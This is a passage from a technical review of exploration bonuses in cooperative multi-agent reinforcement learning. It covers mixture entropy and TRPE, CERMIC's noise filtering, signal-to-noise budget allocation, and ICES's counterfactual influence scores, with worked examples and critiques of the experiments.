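Zamboni and colleagues prove bounds on the gap between the two ways of measuring. Let $K$ be the number of episodes over which the team's coverage counts, $T$ the length of an episode, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of joint states and $|\tilde{\mathcal S}|$ the number of states one agent can be in. $L$ limits how fast the score can change as the distribution changes, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The bounds are

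$$\text{joint: } LT\sqrt{\frac{2|\mathcal S|\ln(2T/\delta)}{K}}, \qquad \text{mixture: } LT\sqrt{\frac{2|\tilde{\mathcal S}|\ln(2T/\delta)}{NK}}.$$

The bound for separate entropies is the mixture's without the $N$.

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 100 cells, two agents have 10,000 joint positions, and the joint bound is about 14 times the mixture bound. With four agents, it is 2,000 times the mixture bound. A team could therefore have excellent joint coverage on average but poor coverage in the few episodes it runs. The mixture bound shrinks as the team grows because extra agents act like extra episodes.

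The bounds are too loose for their numerical values to be very informative. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, 100 cells, two agents and a single episode of 50 steps, the mixture bound is about 1,380, while mixture entropy over 100 cells can't exceed 4.6. Only the way the bounds scale is informative, and even that needs some care. The theorem assumes a finite $L$, but entropy's slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, and a single episode leaves many states unvisited. Smoothing the entropy slightly would avoid this.

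The benefit of a larger team is also less general than the theorem implies. The proof treats $N$ agents over $K$ episodes as $NK$ samples, which is reasonable only if the agents' movements are fairly independent. Suppose a coin flip at the start of each episode puts the whole team in either the left or the right half of a building, with no way across. Averaged over episodes, the team covers both halves evenly, but in any one episode it covers only one half, however many agents it has.

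### Training on the score of a whole episode

Single episodes matter in practice, so Zamboni and colleagues designed Trust Region Pure Exploration (TRPE), an algorithm that directly maximizes single-episode entropy. It repeats three steps.

1. The team plays a batch of episodes, ten in the experiments, and the algorithm computes the chosen entropy for each one.
2. Each agent adjusts its own policy to make high-scoring episodes more likely. It doesn't need new episodes for every small adjustment, because it reweights the old ones by how much more or less likely its new policy is to take the same actions.
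3. The agent stops once its policy has moved a set distance from the one that collected the data, or after 20 adjustments.

The limit in the last step matters because an episode's weight is a product with one factor per step. If a new policy makes every action 10% more likely, the weight of a 50-step episode is 117, and a few episodes can dominate the update.

With the joint or mixture score, TRPE gives one shared bonus for the whole episode, so working out whose actions raised it requires comparing many episodes. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) identifies this credit assignment problem as one of two obstacles to using joint entropy. The other is that joint entropy estimates become less accurate as the team grows.

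No theorem guarantees that TRPE finds the best policies. The paper's strongest convergence result applies to the average distribution instead. If each agent follows its own gradient of the joint or mixture score, the remaining shortfall after $k$ updates is at most proportional to $1/(k+1)$. This result requires exact gradients and assumes that every agent sees the full state, which decentralized agents don't. It also assumes that if the team can produce two state distributions, it can produce any average of them. That assumption can fail even with full information. For example, two agents that choose left or right independently can both always go left or both always go right, but they can't do each half the time without sometimes going different ways.

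Covering a space within one episode also requires memory, since an agent must know where it has already been. Zamboni and colleagues show that when the best plan depends on this history, a policy based only on the present generally has to choose at random. The agents in their secret-room task see only their own position and whether the door is open.

### The secret room

The secret room, a task from Liu and colleagues' work on shared goals, is a 10 × 10 grid divided into two rooms by a door. Both agents start in the same room. As in the grids of Jiang and colleagues, one agent must hold the door open for the other. In this task, it does so by staying on or next to a switch in a corner of either room.

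A rough calculation shows why this sacrifice affects the three scores differently. Suppose each room has 50 cells, an episode lasts 50 steps, and walking distances don't matter. In the first plan, both agents stay in the starting room and each visits all 50 cells. In the second, agent 1 stands on the switch for ten steps and then visits 40 other cells, while agent 2 covers the second room.

| Plan | Joint | Agent 1's own | Agent 2's own | Mixture |
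|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Agent 1 holds the door | 3.91 | 3.45 | 3.91 | 4.37 |

Only the mixed score makes the second plan worthwhile. Under separate scores, helping lowers agent 1's score and doesn't raise agent 2's. The joint score is the same for both plans, because every step of each produces a new pair of positions, which is the most a 50-step episode allows. Agents can reach that maximum without covering even one room. If one uses seven cells and the other uses eight, they have 56 possible pairs, more than they can visit in one episode.

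In the experiment with 50-step episodes and no task reward, the trained teams behaved much as this calculation suggests. Agents trained on joint entropy achieved varied combinations but didn't cover the rooms evenly. Agents trained on separate entropies concentrated on a restricted area. Both groups had high joint entropy but low mixture entropy. Agents trained on mixture entropy divided the space between them, and their mixture and joint entropy both rose.

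Zamboni and colleagues then rewarded the agents with 100 for reaching the far corner of the closed room and nothing otherwise. They trained the team with a multi-agent version of TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from either the pre-trained policies or policies that chose actions uniformly at random. With 150-step episodes, pre-training on the mixture made learning faster, while pre-training on joint entropy made no substantial difference. With 50-step episodes, the mixture's advantage was much larger, and the team also performed better at the end of training. Pre-training on separate entropies was worse than no pre-training.

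The harm from separate entropies may have a cause other than selfish exploration. Zamboni and colleagues suggest that pre-training with separate entropies probably left the agents with almost deterministic policies. Agents with such policies rarely try different actions, so the team would struggle to find a distant reward regardless of where the agents had learned to go. Adding some randomness to the policies before training on the task would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

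Each of these curves averages only four runs. They compare ways of starting the same algorithm, so they don't show how TRPE compares with a count bonus or with any of the methods designed for sparse rewards in teams. With the settings listed in the paper, pre-training also used 50 times as many episodes as training on the task (10,000 rounds of ten episodes, compared with 100 rounds of 20). That much pre-training could be worthwhile for a factory with dozens of tasks, but the secret-room test had a single goal.

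### A two-joint arm, and what agents must have in common

The other test environment, Reacher, is a simulated arm with two joints, each controlled by an agent that observes only that joint's angle. A target appears at one of four points at the edge of the arm's reach, and the team earns a reward of 1 when the tip of the arm comes close enough to it.

Zamboni and colleagues tested the pre-trained policies here without training them on the task. Policies from joint and mixture pre-training performed about as well as a team that had trained on the task for 20,000 samples, while policies from separate pre-training did worse. Results varied enormously after joint pre-training, with the worst no better than a randomly initialized policy, but they varied less after mixture pre-training.

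Division of labor explains why the mixture helps in the secret room, where two agents in different cells cover more ground than two in the same cell. That explanation doesn't readily carry over to the arm. A shoulder joint at 30 degrees and an elbow at 90 degrees haven't divided any territory between them, even if the pooled distribution treats the two angles as two places. Some other effect of the training, perhaps on how random the policies remain, may have contributed to the mixture's benefit for the arm.

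The definition of the mixture raises the same difficulty because it requires all agents to have the same set of possible states. The paper proposes padding the states of unlike agents until their formats match, but a drone's padded states may still never coincide with a ground robot's. If they never do, the KL term equals $\ln N$ whatever the two do. Mixture entropy then equals the average of the separate entropies plus a constant, so it gives the agents no incentive to divide the work.

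Both environments are small and have only two agents. The entropy estimate needs discrete states, so Zamboni and colleagues divided each dimension of the arm's state into ten bins. The published version, *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still concludes that mixture entropy offers an excellent trade-off between tractability and performance. The secret room supports this for two agents that need to spread out within a short episode, but it does not test larger teams, where the theory predicts the mixture's greatest advantage.

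### Fifty policies in separate worlds

*K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, deals with the scale but changes the problem. It maximizes the same pooled entropy for up to 50 policies in continuous robot-control tasks, mostly variations on a simulated four-legged robot. It replaces the bins with an entropy estimate based on the distance from each visited state to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among all the states that any policy visited. Larger distances mean that the visits are more spread out, so the estimate is higher. A policy can raise the score by moving away from places that the other policies already cover.

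The policies share most of one neural network, which saves memory, but each has its own output layers so it can specialize. For a new task, De Paola and colleagues try out the policies and continue training from the most promising one. This worked better than starting from random behavior or from a single policy trained to explore everything, because a varied collection is more likely to contain a policy close to what the task needs.

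Each policy, however, runs in its own copy of the environment, so a change in one policy never alters the consequences of another's actions. For example, no policy can open a door for another or block its way. Only the entropy score depends on all the policies together.

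## Repairing the signal: separating noise from teammates' behaviour (CERMIC, 2025) and damping fluctuations

A good definition of exploration is of little use if the learning system estimates it badly. Most bonuses rely on neural networks, which can lose information about where the team has been and can produce high bonuses for randomness that isn't worth exploring. Several methods are designed to correct these errors in the bonus itself.

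### Places that become novel again

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the forgetting problem revisitation. It affects bonuses that need a network to estimate a probability. CDS, for example, rewards agents for behaving differently from one another, so its network must estimate how likely an observation is for each agent. After the team moves to a new area, training on the new experience makes the network less accurate about the old area. The bonus there can rise again and draw the agents back.

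To detect this, Li and colleagues compare the distributions of the team's joint observations at different points in training. They count a revisit when the current distribution is close to an earlier one but the team's observations differed more in between. In a 6 × 12 maze, agents trained with MAVEN, another exploration method for teams, had returned after 500,000 steps to joint observations like those they made at around 100,000 steps.

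The remedy multiplies the bonus by a factor $\alpha$ that is small in familiar situations:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{o'} K(o,o')}+\epsilon}, \qquad K(o,o') = \frac{\epsilon}{d(o,o')^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $o$ is the current joint observation, $d$ is the ordinary distance between two observations, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The sum runs over the ten nearest neighbors of $o$ in a buffer that stores joint observations every ten episodes and never deletes them. The factor is 0.32 if all ten neighbors are identical to $o$, and 9.9 if they are all at distance 1. The rule uses no neural network, so it avoids the forgetting that can occur when a network is trained on new data.

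However, searching a large buffer is slow, so Li and colleagues use ten randomly drawn observations instead. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 observations, of which 50 are identical to the current one and the rest are at distance 1. The true nearest neighbors would give a factor of 0.32, but ten random draws miss all 50 matches about 95% of the time and give 9.9. Random sampling therefore lowers the factor mainly in places where the team spends a large share of its time. If half of the stored observations match, the factor is typically about 0.45. That may be enough to push a team out of its starting area, where the CDS and MAVEN agents kept wandering.

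In the maze, the team receives a reward of 100 only if its two agents reach different corners at the same time. Of the five methods tested, only CDS with the scaled bonus learned to do this. It also beat plain CDS on three StarCraft maps with no reward until the end, and it did best in five of six football settings. In the remaining setting, its success rate dropped suddenly midway through training, then recovered to nearly 100%. Li and colleagues explain that the player with the ball could pass to either of two teammates and both routes worked equally well, so continued exploration had little benefit.

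Each result comes from three runs. Li and colleagues used the same CDS settings with and without scaling, although the scaling factor can make the bonus ten times larger, so some of the improvement could come from a stronger bonus. They could have tested this by running plain CDS with a higher bonus weight.

Scaling the bonus by familiarity does not protect it from randomness and may make the problem worse. An observation full of static has no close neighbors in the buffer, so its bonus grows.

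### Why a surprise may be worth keeping

Suppose robot A is searching the damaged building and sees three things it did not predict. A broken lamp flickers, a corridor has collapsed, and robot B walks up to the stairs and turns back. The flicker is noise, like the noisy TV, but A learns about the building from the collapsed corridor. B's behavior suggests that the stairs are blocked, and A can use that information without going there. A bonus based only on the size of the prediction error could be the same for all three.

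In 2022, Kim and colleagues tried to make a team's bonus less sensitive to random transitions by adding the unfamiliarity of the whole state to that of an agent's observation. *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) introduces CERMIC (Curiosity Enhancement via Robust Multi-Agent Intention Calibration), which is also meant to preserve what agents can learn from watching each other. It is designed for agents that see only part of the environment and can't communicate, and it can be added to existing learning algorithms.

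### Filtering by compression

CERMIC builds on a single-agent method by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*. Both use the information bottleneck, a principle for learning a short description of an input that keeps only what helps predict something else. Let $s_t$ be an encoding of the current observation, $a_t$ the action, and $x_t$ the description, or code. Training aims to maximize

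$$I(x_t; s_{t+1}) - \alpha\, I(x_t; [s_t, a_t]),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\alpha$ is now a weight. The first term rewards the code for predicting the next state, and the second penalizes it for storing details of the present one. The flickering lamp costs space in the code but doesn't help predict anything, so training should leave it out.

Bai and colleagues tested their version on 18 Atari games, training without the games' own scores, and it did best on 15. They then covered part of the screen with a box of random noise. On Alien and TimePilot, the noise barely affected their method. On Breakout, both their method and the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues failed, probably because the box often hid the ball, and a filter can't recover information that the noise covers.

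### Adding a model of the teammates

CERMIC extends this filter in several steps.

1. A small network checks whether the agent can see any teammates or opponents.
2. If it can, CERMIC updates a graph with one node for each agent. A node contains a prediction of that agent's state, and the links between nodes describe relative positions.
3. Another network condenses the graph into a list of numbers, $f$, which Pan and colleagues treat as the other agents' inferred intentions.
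4. CERMIC uses $f$ to adjust how strongly training compresses the code.

For the last step, let $\Psi = \log \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t,a_t)}{q(x_t)}$, where $q$ is a standard normal distribution, the same for every situation. A large $\Psi$ means that the code contains a lot of information specific to the present. Instead of minimizing its average, CERMIC requires $\Psi$ to stay below a ceiling $\bar c$ with high probability. This leads to the loss

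$$L_{upper} = \max\{0,\ \mu(f) + \kappa\sqrt{\Sigma} - \bar c\},$$

where $\mu(f)$ is the mean of $\Psi$ after adjustment for the other agents, $\Sigma$ is its variance, and $\kappa$ is a safety margin.

The margin comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, whatever the shape of its distribution. The margin also allows for errors in the estimated mean and variance. If $\Psi$ may exceed the ceiling 10% of the time, its true mean may differ from the estimated mean by about 0.32 standard deviations, and the average squared distance of $\Psi$ from the estimated mean may be 10% larger than the estimated variance, then $\kappa \approx 3.3$. With a normal distribution and exact estimates, $\kappa = 1.28$ would be enough.

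A second loss of the same kind stops $\Psi$ from shrinking indefinitely. The full training loss adds the two and subtracts a weighted reward for predicting the next state. Of the three weights Pan and colleagues tested, the smallest (0.2) gave the highest scores on all five tasks, while the largest (1.0) gave lower but steadier scores.

### When the model of the teammates is wrong

An untrained model of other agents could do harm, because CERMIC would adjust the filter using poor guesses about their intentions. Pan and colleagues therefore multiply $f$ by a factor that measures how consistent these guesses are. The factor is the mutual information between the current $f$ and two earlier quantities, the previous $f$ and the latest task reward. The factor should be low early in training, so the guesses have little influence then.

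But consistent guesses can still be wrong. If the model always confuses robot B with robot C, its errors are perfectly regular. The task reward is supposed to help, since agents that misunderstand the task should receive rewards they did not expect. But until the team first succeeds, the reward is always zero and carries no information. At that stage, the factor measures only how well the previous $f$ predicts the next one, so a teammate that paces up and down a corridor for no reason would score well.

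The estimate of this factor also has a technical weakness. It comes from a network that learns to distinguish the true $f$ from false examples. The proof assumes that these examples are drawn independently from the range of possible values, but Pan and colleagues describe making them by adding noise to the true $f$. Distinguishing $f$ from a noisy copy is a different problem, so the proven bounds may not hold.

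In the experiments, agents using CERMIC often learned more slowly at first than agents using some other methods. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a model of other agents from scratch. When they trained that model beforehand on true labels from the simulator, the agents learned significantly faster. The labels included which agents were visible, their relative positions and their internal state encodings.

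It is unclear whether the main results also benefited from such labels. An appendix describes this advance training as part of the method, but the main text presents it as an extra experiment. If the main results used it, CERMIC was trained with information that the other methods lacked.

### The bonus and its guarantee

In theory, CERMIC's bonus is the square root of its Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a new transition changes the system's beliefs about its own parameters. Static is unpredictable, but once the system has seen enough of it, another example hardly changes those beliefs. ICES (*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*) also uses Bayesian surprise to resist noise.

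Pan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the bonus $r$ satisfies

$$\rho\, b \le r \le \sqrt{2}\,\rho\, b, \qquad b = \sqrt{\eta^\top \Lambda^{-1}\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a list of features for the current state and action, $\Lambda$ summarizes the features seen so far, and $\rho$ is a constant. The expression for $b$ is essentially the bonus that Böhmer and colleagues used in the hunting task. With one feature per situation and a two-number code, the bonus is 0.83 on the first visit and 0.10 on the hundredth, even if what follows each visit is random.

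The proof requires the next state to be a linear function of known features, plus normally distributed noise. The function's parameters must also stay fixed, but from one agent's viewpoint they change as its teammates learn. The proof doesn't involve the graph of teammates or the filtering losses. Bai and colleagues had already proved bounds for one agent that are identical except for a renamed constant.

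In practice, CERMIC also uses a different bonus, because calculating beliefs about all of a network's parameters is too difficult. This bonus is the square root of the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal one. For a code of one number, it is 0.90 if the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25, and zero if the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Visit counts don't appear in this calculation. Training should pull the codes of familiar situations toward the standard distribution, but the codes have to keep some information to predict what comes next.

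The bonus may never disappear, because its KL divergence is the average of $\Psi$ for a given situation, and CERMIC's second loss stops $\Psi$ from becoming too small. Pan and colleagues argue that curiosity fades with familiarity and show a plot of the bonus declining, but the plot covers only one episode. In their algorithm the networks learn only between episodes, so learning can't explain the decline. A plot of the average bonus over all of training would have been more informative.

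### Fifteen tasks

Pan and colleagues tested CERMIC on nine tasks from VMAS, a simulator of robots moving in two dimensions, four social games from Melting Pot, and two battles from SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark. They removed intermediate rewards from most of the VMAS tasks and both battles during training, then used the original rewards to measure final performance. The comparison included MACE, the method of Jiang and colleagues, and DB, the bonus of Bai and colleagues. These are some of the scores, where higher is better and MAPPO is a standard algorithm that trains policies with a central critic:

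| Task | MAPPO | MAPPO with DB | MACE | QPLEX with ICES | MAPPO with CERMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking | −0.37 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Balance | 60.3 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 67.3 |
| Sampling | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.1 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| Chicken | 8.44 | 8.47 | 8.94 | 9.07 | 10.03 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4.93 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.42 | 6.74 |
| StarCraft, Protoss units | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

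Pan and colleagues combined CERMIC with QMIX as well as MAPPO. The better of the two versions was best or tied for best on 12 of the 15 tasks, but counting the better version gives CERMIC two chances on each task. The MAPPO version alone matched or beat every rival method on ten.

The comparison with DB is more useful because both bonuses have the same practical form and run on the same learning algorithm. CERMIC scored higher on all 15 tasks. Without a model of teammates, DB scored below plain MAPPO on six of them, which fits the view that other agents interfere with a single-agent bonus. Some of CERMIC's clearest gains came in the social games, where an agent's reward depends heavily on what others do.

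A test with larger teams supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than Pan and colleagues suggest. They measured each agent's contribution in the Balance task with teams of two, four, six and eight agents. With DB, the contribution rose before it fell (12.3, 13.7, 13.6 and 12.1). With CERMIC, it was 14.4, 16.7, 16.4 and 17.3.

Removing CERMIC's filtering losses lowered the score on all five tasks tested, and by more than removing the loss for predicting the next state. In Flocking, the score fell from 1.06 to 0.72 and its reported spread grew from 0.12 to 0.48. Replacing the graph with a simpler recurrent memory lowered the Flocking score to 0.78. No experiment kept the filter while removing the information about other agents, or held the consistency factor constant. The ablations therefore support the filter and the graph, but they don't show whether the adjustment for unreliable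 guesses works. Pan and colleagues also don't state how many runs their averages include.

### Did CERMIC filter out noise?

Sparse rewards, partial observation and changing teammates all make these tasks difficult, so a higher score is not evidence of better noise filtering. The only direct test adds boxes of random noise to observations in two further VMAS tasks, Simple Adversary and Ball Trajectory. Agents with CERMIC had steadier learning curves than the others, by a wider margin than without noise.

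The curves varied less in Simple Adversary than in Ball Trajectory. Pan and colleagues think this is because Simple Adversary involves both teammates and opponents, which gives agents more social information to help them filter noise. But the tasks differ in many other ways. A box of static is also the easiest kind of noise to recognize, so it doesn't test whether CERMIC can separate a teammate that acts randomly from one whose behavior is informative. An experiment could include both kinds of teammate and measure the bonus for watching each.

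*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a test of this kind for single agents. It uses images of handwritten digits, with some predictable transitions and some random ones, and records the bonus for each type separately. With a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, both bonuses fell to zero after about 150 steps. With AMA, an earlier method designed to resist noise, this took about 400 steps, and until then the bonus was higher for random transitions. Final task scores would not have revealed this temporary difference.

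### Turning down an unsteady bonus

Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, accept that some bonuses will be noisy and reduce their influence. Agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i = r^{ext} + \beta\, h_i\, r_i^{int},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of exploration for the whole team and $h_i$ adjusts it for each agent. The adjustment depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of the agent's bonus, which is its squared mean divided by its variance. If two agents both average a bonus of 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, their ratios are 25 and 1. The first agent explores more and the second less.

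The bonus is based on successor distance, an estimate of how hard it is to get from one state to another. An agent earns more for reaching states far from those it visited earlier in the episode. According to Oh and colleagues, this bonus is steady for an agent that can explore alone but fluctuates for one that depends on its teammates.

Their method therefore treats teammates in almost the opposite way to CERMIC. If robot A's discoveries depend on when B opens a door, A's bonus fluctuates and the method reduces it, even though A may need to explore there. A steady bonus is also not necessarily informative. An agent that earns a bonus of 10 in one episode out of ten has a ratio of 0.11, while one that earns exactly 1 in every episode has no noise.

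In ten runs on each of seven benchmarks, including a battle with 27 agents, the full method had the highest return or was statistically tied for it. Training collapsed when Oh and colleagues replaced successor distance with RND, visit counts or entropy, so the adjustment does not work with every bonus.

The team-wide strength $\beta$ falls as the average return rises, following an S-shaped curve around a target return. This removes most of the bonus once the team performs well. But if the bonus itself keeps the return low, $\beta$ stays near its maximum.

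## Paying each agent for its own effect on the world: ICES (2024)

Filtering or damping a bonus does not determine which agent should receive it. ICES scores each agent by how much its own action changed the whole team's situation. Xinran Li, Zifan Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

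The ICES paper objects to adding a shared bonus to the task reward because it changes the goal of training and creates a second credit assignment problem. That problem is harder to solve because the bonus changes over time. Bonuses based on each agent's own experience avoid it, but the agents may then coordinate less. ICES gives each agent its own bonus but calculates it from the global state, which is available during centralized training.

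### Two predictions for each action

To score agent $i$, ICES makes two predictions of what the team's situation will be one step later. One uses the global state $s_t$ and every agent's action, $\mathbf{u}_t$. The other uses the same state and every action except agent $i$'s, $\mathbf{u}_t^{-i}$. The score is the KL divergence between them:

$$r_t^i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf{u}_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf{u}_t^{-i})\,\big]$$

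Here $z_{t+1}$ is a latent state, a short code that a network learns for the next global state. Like ICES, COMA compares what happened with an average over one agent's possible actions. But COMA compares values, which carry little information before the first reward, while ICES compares predicted states and so works from the start.

Xinran Li and colleagues call this score Bayesian surprise. In CERMIC's theory, the term meant a change in the system's beliefs about its own parameters, which shrinks as the system learns. In ICES it means a change in the prediction, which can stay large no matter how familiar the situation is, so ICES rewards influence rather than novelty.

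Suppose an agent can push a crate or wait. The crate's next position averages 2 after a push and 0 after a wait, with normally distributed noise of variance 1 either way. For normal distributions with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$, the divergence is

$$\frac12\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2} - 1\right].$$

The prediction made without the agent's action has to cover both possibilities. If the agent pushes half the time, the best-fitting single normal distribution has mean 1 and variance 2, and a push scores $\frac12[\ln 2 + 1 - 1] \approx 0.35$. The result depends on the agent's habits:

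| Share of pushes in the data | Score for pushing | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 1.21 |

If the crate were a screen of static that the agent can't affect, the two predictions would be identical, so the score would be zero however strong the static. Noise also lowers the score of real effects. If the crate's position had a noise variance of 16, a push would score only 0.03 in the 50% case.

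Static that an agent can switch on, however, does earn a reward. If the screen's variance is 9 when it is on and 1 when it is off, and the agent turns it on 10% of the time, turning it on scores 1.20 and leaving it off scores 0.07. The television in Burda and colleagues' maze was similar because the agent could change its channel.

The score solves the problem of the switch that opens a door upstairs, where separate curiosity bonuses gave agent 1 nothing for pressing it. The door is part of the global state, so pressing the switch changes the prediction and earns agent 1 credit. Agent 2 sees the door open but gets no credit, because its action has no effect on the door.

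### Why the two predictions share a decoder

ICES compresses the global state, which can contain many numbers, with a conditional variational autoencoder. This kind of network has an encoder that turns its input into a probability distribution over short codes and a decoder that reconstructs the full data from a code.

ICES has one encoder that receives all the actions and another that receives all except agent $i$'s. Each has a companion network that also receives the actual next state. A single decoder learns to reconstruct the next state from either companion's code, while each encoder learns to match its companion's distribution without access to the next state. After training, the encoders supply the two predictions.

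If the two models trained separately, each could learn its own code. One might represent "the door is open" by a number near 1 and the other by a number near −1. If both had a variance of 0.25, the divergence would be 8 even though the predictions agree. A shared decoder pushes both encoders toward the same code. In the experiments, two separate autoencoders did worse, and so did a version that measured ordinary distance between raw states.

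Estimates from a shared decoder can still be wrong. If an action has no effect but the two predicted means differ by half a standard deviation, the agent receives an intrinsic reward of 0.125. Because a divergence is never negative, these errors can't cancel out over many steps, and an idle agent can collect a small bonus for as long as the errors persist.

### An explorer that sees the global state

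ICES gives every agent its own explorer, whereas ICQL uses one central agent. Like that central agent, the explorers exist only during training, and the deployed policies don't learn from the explorers' bonus.

1. The deployed policies learn Q-values with QMIX or QPLEX from the task reward. Each uses only its agent's own observations and past actions.
2. Each agent's exploration policy also sees the global state. It maximizes the agent's immediate score plus $\beta$ times the entropy of its own choices, which keeps it from always picking the same action.
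3. At every step, each agent independently takes the exploration policy's action with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise the action with its highest Q-value.
4. After training, only the deployed policies remain.

In football, $\alpha$ started at 0.1 or 0.2 and fell to 0.05. On most StarCraft maps it stayed at 0.1. The other setting, $\beta$, determines how strongly the scores steer exploration. With fixed scores, the best exploration policy chooses an action that scores $r$ with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.02$, the value in one football scenario, an action that scores 0.02 more than another is 2.7 times as likely. On the hardest StarCraft map, $\beta$ was 0.5, so the same preference required a difference of 0.5. Xinran Li and colleagues found that performance held up across a reasonable range of both settings, but the best results required tuning for each task.

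Directed exploration can help a team coordinate, but rarely for several steps in a row. Suppose neither robot's deployed policy lifts the fallen beam but both exploration policies always do. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the robots lift together in 1% of steps, compared with 0.04% under ε-greedy exploration with five actions. If they had to hold the beam for three steps, each attempt would have a one-in-a-million chance of success. ICQL avoids this problem because its central agent controls the whole team for a full episode.

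An explorer that sees hidden information can make the deployed agents overvalue a guess, as with the prey hidden on the left or right. This error should be smaller when the explorer chooses only 5–20% of actions than when it controls half of all episodes.

### Football and StarCraft

The football tests cover a three-against-one attack with a goalkeeper, a corner kick and a counterattack. The team earns 100 for scoring and loses 1 for conceding a goal or for letting the ball or a player return to its own half. The StarCraft battles use four easy maps and one hard map. The team earns 200 for a win and 10 for each enemy killed, and loses 5 for each of its own units killed.

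Xinran Li and colleagues compared ICES with QMIX, EMC, CDS, MAVEN, MASER (which creates subgoals from stored experience) and ADER (which adapts how randomly each agent acts). They averaged results over eight runs in football and five in StarCraft. Overall, ICES on QMIX outperformed the other methods built on QMIX, and in football ICES on QPLEX outperformed EMC on QPLEX. On a StarCraft map where two units fight one stationary enemy, only ICES had begun to win after two million steps.

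The shaded bands around the curves show 50% confidence intervals, which are about a third as wide as the more usual 95% intervals. Small gaps between the curves are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

In the StarCraft experiments, Xinran Li and colleagues also added a penalty of −0.02 per step, because agents that hadn't yet learned to fight tended to prolong episodes by running away. They describe this penalty as an intrinsic reward, but a constant penalty can't influence an exploration policy that considers only its immediate score, because every action loses the same amount. To shorten episodes, the penalty would have to be part of the reward that trains the deployed policies, which would then not be learning from the task reward alone. It could matter most in the battle against the single enemy, where the first positive reward is for winning and fleeing units avoid the penalty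 for dying.

These rewards are also not the sparsest possible. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) tested other methods on StarCraft battles where the only reward was +1 or −1 at the end. MASER, which had done well when rewards were only partly sparse, struggled to learn in these battles.

In the last experiment, the agents observed images instead of lists of numbers. Two knights and two archers earned a point for each zombie they killed. ICES again improved on QMIX.

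### What the ablations separate

Xinran Li and colleagues ran their ablations on two tasks, the three-against-one attack and the battle against the single enemy. In the first ablation, every agent's exploration policy learned from one collective score, the effect of all the agents' actions together. In the football attack, ICES won over 60% of the time with individual scores, compared with 40% with the collective score. (The underlying plots show average scores, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.)

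They attribute the drop to rewarding the wrong players, since the player with the ball has most of the influence. A more accurate explanation may be that the collective score is noisy. Suppose a teammate's pass earns everyone a score of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, regardless of what a distant player does. The distant player's actions then all have the same average score. With enough data, the player learns no false preference among them, but the swings between 0 and 2 can hide the small effects of its own actions.

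Another variant added up the individual scores and put the sum into the team's reward, as earlier methods had done. It performed worse still. Xinran Li and colleagues present this same variant in two ablations, first as evidence for paying agents individually and then as evidence for separate exploration policies. It changes both at once, so it can't show how much either contributes. For the football attack, the comparisons are:

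| | Bonus trains a separate exploration policy | Bonus joins the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own score | over 60% | no experiment |
| One score for the team | 40% | lower still |

The summed variant also differs from ICES in that it counts the bonus over the whole episode instead of one step, has no exploration policy that sees the global state, and gives results that depend on the bonus's weight relative to the task reward. Even the comparison between individual and collective scores changes both what the score measures and who receives it.

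Zhang and colleagues had tested individual bonuses without separate policies, and Liu and colleagues had tested separate policies without individual bonuses. Both results fit the argument for ICES, but neither experiment used the ICES score.

The clearest ablation kept the separate exploration policies but hid the global state from them. In the battle against the single enemy, the win rate fell from 60% to 20%. Böhmer and colleagues had suspected that ICQL was fast because its central agent saw the true state, and this experiment supports the same explanation for much of ICES's success. A useful next experiment would test a simpler bonus, such as a visit count, with an exploration policy that also sees the global state.

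### A score that changes with the agents' habits

In ICES, a drifting bonus no longer changes what the deployed agents are trying to achieve, but the exploration policies still have a changing objective. The score compares an action with what the agent usually does in the recorded data, so it changes as behavior changes, even if the environment and the network's code stay the same.

Suppose robot A lifts in 99% of the recorded cases in which B lifts, and the beam rises only if both do. With exact predictions, A's score is the negative logarithm of how often the observed outcome occurs when B lifts. Lifting earns $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$, and letting go earns $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The exploration policy first favored lifting but now favors letting go. This may still be useful exploration, but the score is not a stable measure of A's contribution.

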